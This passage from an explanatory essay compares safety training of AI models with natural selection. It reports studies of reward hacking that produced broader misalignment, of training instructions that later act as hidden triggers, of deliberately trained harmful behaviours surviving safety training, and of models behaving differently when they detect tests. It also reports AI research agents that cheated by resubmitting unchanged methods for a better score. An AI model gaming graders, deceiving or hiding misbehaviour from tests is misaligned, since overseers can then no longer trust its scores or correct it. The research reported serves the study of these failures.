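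Correction was much less complete in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used a more realistic training process. The models had learned reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and had become misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents. The safety training had corrected behaviour in the kind of situation it covered, and chat tests alone would not have detected the misalignment that remained.

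MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with prevention. They used inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with being malicious in general. This reduced broader misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such an instruction can later act as a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that gave the reason. When they repeated the instruction in tests on other subjects, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. The experiments were small and used supplied answers rather than reinforcement learning, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in Claude.

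In 2024, Hubinger and other colleagues had already found that some harmful behaviours they deliberately trained into models survived later safety training. This gave reason to doubt that safety training always removes such hidden behaviour.

Testers who do not know what the bad training examples looked like are unlikely to guess the right trigger. Measurements inside the model might help. Wang and colleagues identified an internal feature associated with toxic characters. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

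### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could themselves devise training to correct ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

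The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the new training closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. Agents therefore had to find training that worked on every test. This requirement serves much the same purpose as moving the coin, because a shortcut is less likely to work on several different tests than on one. When the agents had only one test to improve, the results did not carry over to others.

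Chen and colleagues ran several tests of whether the improvements extended beyond the tests used to choose the methods. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in longer conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it. These results are better evidence of a general change than higher scores on the tests used to choose the methods. They don't establish that the models' goals changed, because every test measured a failure the researchers had already identified. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

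In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model's score to 65% on a behavioural test covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Because the agent used this test to guide its search, the result is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere than the results on the unseen tests.

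Models may also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. The researchers rejected any training that made models detect tests more often, which helps to rule out this explanation for higher scores. But a model that could already detect some tests might still behave differently outside them.

The agents sometimes pursued a proxy goal of their own. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts from their results.

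### Updates compared with generations

The number of updates is a poor measure of how well training corrects a wrong goal. Wang and colleagues needed only 35 updates to remove nearly all the misaligned answers from their main test, and 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. The original CoinRun agent went through about 73,000 updates, or 293,000 counting its four parallel workers separately, without learning to go to the coin. At thirty years each, 73,000 generations would take more than two million years. As with the red doors, more training on the same levels could not expose the mistake.

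A better comparison is how much of the gap each generation of selection or course of training closes. On the earlier estimate, the first generation of selection would close about a tenth of the gap between the Danish women's average and replacement level. In Anthropic's study, one course of safety training closed the whole gap in chat-like tests but as little as 30% of it in some agent tasks. Training can therefore work much faster than selection, but a single figure for its speed would be misleading.

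This difference between situations arises because developers choose the examples and can overlook a situation that matters. But nobody chooses the environment in which people have children, and selection acts on all births there, including those with causes no researcher has thought of.

Selection and training also differ in what remains after a partial correction. Selection makes some genetic variants more common without changing the people who carry the others. If conditions later reverse, those people may have larger families than the rest, and the population can change direction. Training alters a single set of parameters, which every copy of the model then shares. An old trait kept by 0.41% of a population would be absent from the rest, but after Dubiński and colleagues' retraining, every copy of the model would have the same 0.41% chance of giving a misaligned answer to their questions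 in the coding format, or about 4,100 misaligned answers per million such requests.
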